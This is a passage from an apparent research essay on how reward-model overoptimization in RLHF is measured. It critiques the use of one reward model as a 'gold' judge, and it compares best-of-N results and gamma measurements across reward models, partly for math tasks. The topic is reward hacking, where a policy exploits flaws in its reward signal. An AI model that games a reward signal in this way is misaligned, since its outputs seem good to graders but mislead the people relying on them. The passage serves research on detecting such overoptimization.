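Most of these curves share a weakness because they use another reward model's score as the "true" quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models resemble one another. If the proxy and gold models both overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising as answers get longer, and the plot shows no overoptimization where human readers would see plenty. Gao and colleagues' setup also leaves out errors in the human labels, such as a preference for answers that only look right.

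*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in best-of-N sampling with N up to 405. The standard Bradley-Terry model reached the highest proxy scores and the lowest gold scores. The gold scores came from a public reward model that, judging by its name, was trained on the same preference data as the three proxies. If so, errors that come from that data would not show up in the gold scores. *Personalized RewardBench* grades the optimized answers with a language-model judge and written rubrics. This avoids shared training data but not the biases that judges and reward models have in common.

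For tasks with checkable answers, the tester can do without a gold model. Kim and colleagues measured $\gamma$ both ways, once against final answers and once against Skywork's process reward model, the best of the 14 at selecting correct solutions. For the MetaMATH policy, the two versions of $\gamma$ have a calculated correlation of 0.99 across the other 13 reward models. The $r^2$ values of the sixteen designs were 0.01 to 0.11 lower with the gold model, and the designs came out in nearly the same order. In mathematics, then, a strong gold model is a good substitute. (Their figures for the Llama policy can't confirm this. For 12 of the 13 reward models, the value of $\gamma$ against checked answers is the value against the gold model multiplied by 1.764, so the two are probably not separate measurements.)

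This agreement is weak evidence about essays or advice, which have no answer key to check the gold model against. People could instead rate just the answers that the reward models select. Even so, estimating a win rate to within 5 points takes about 400 ratings, so ten reward models at five values of N would need around 20,000, or fewer if several models pick the same answers.
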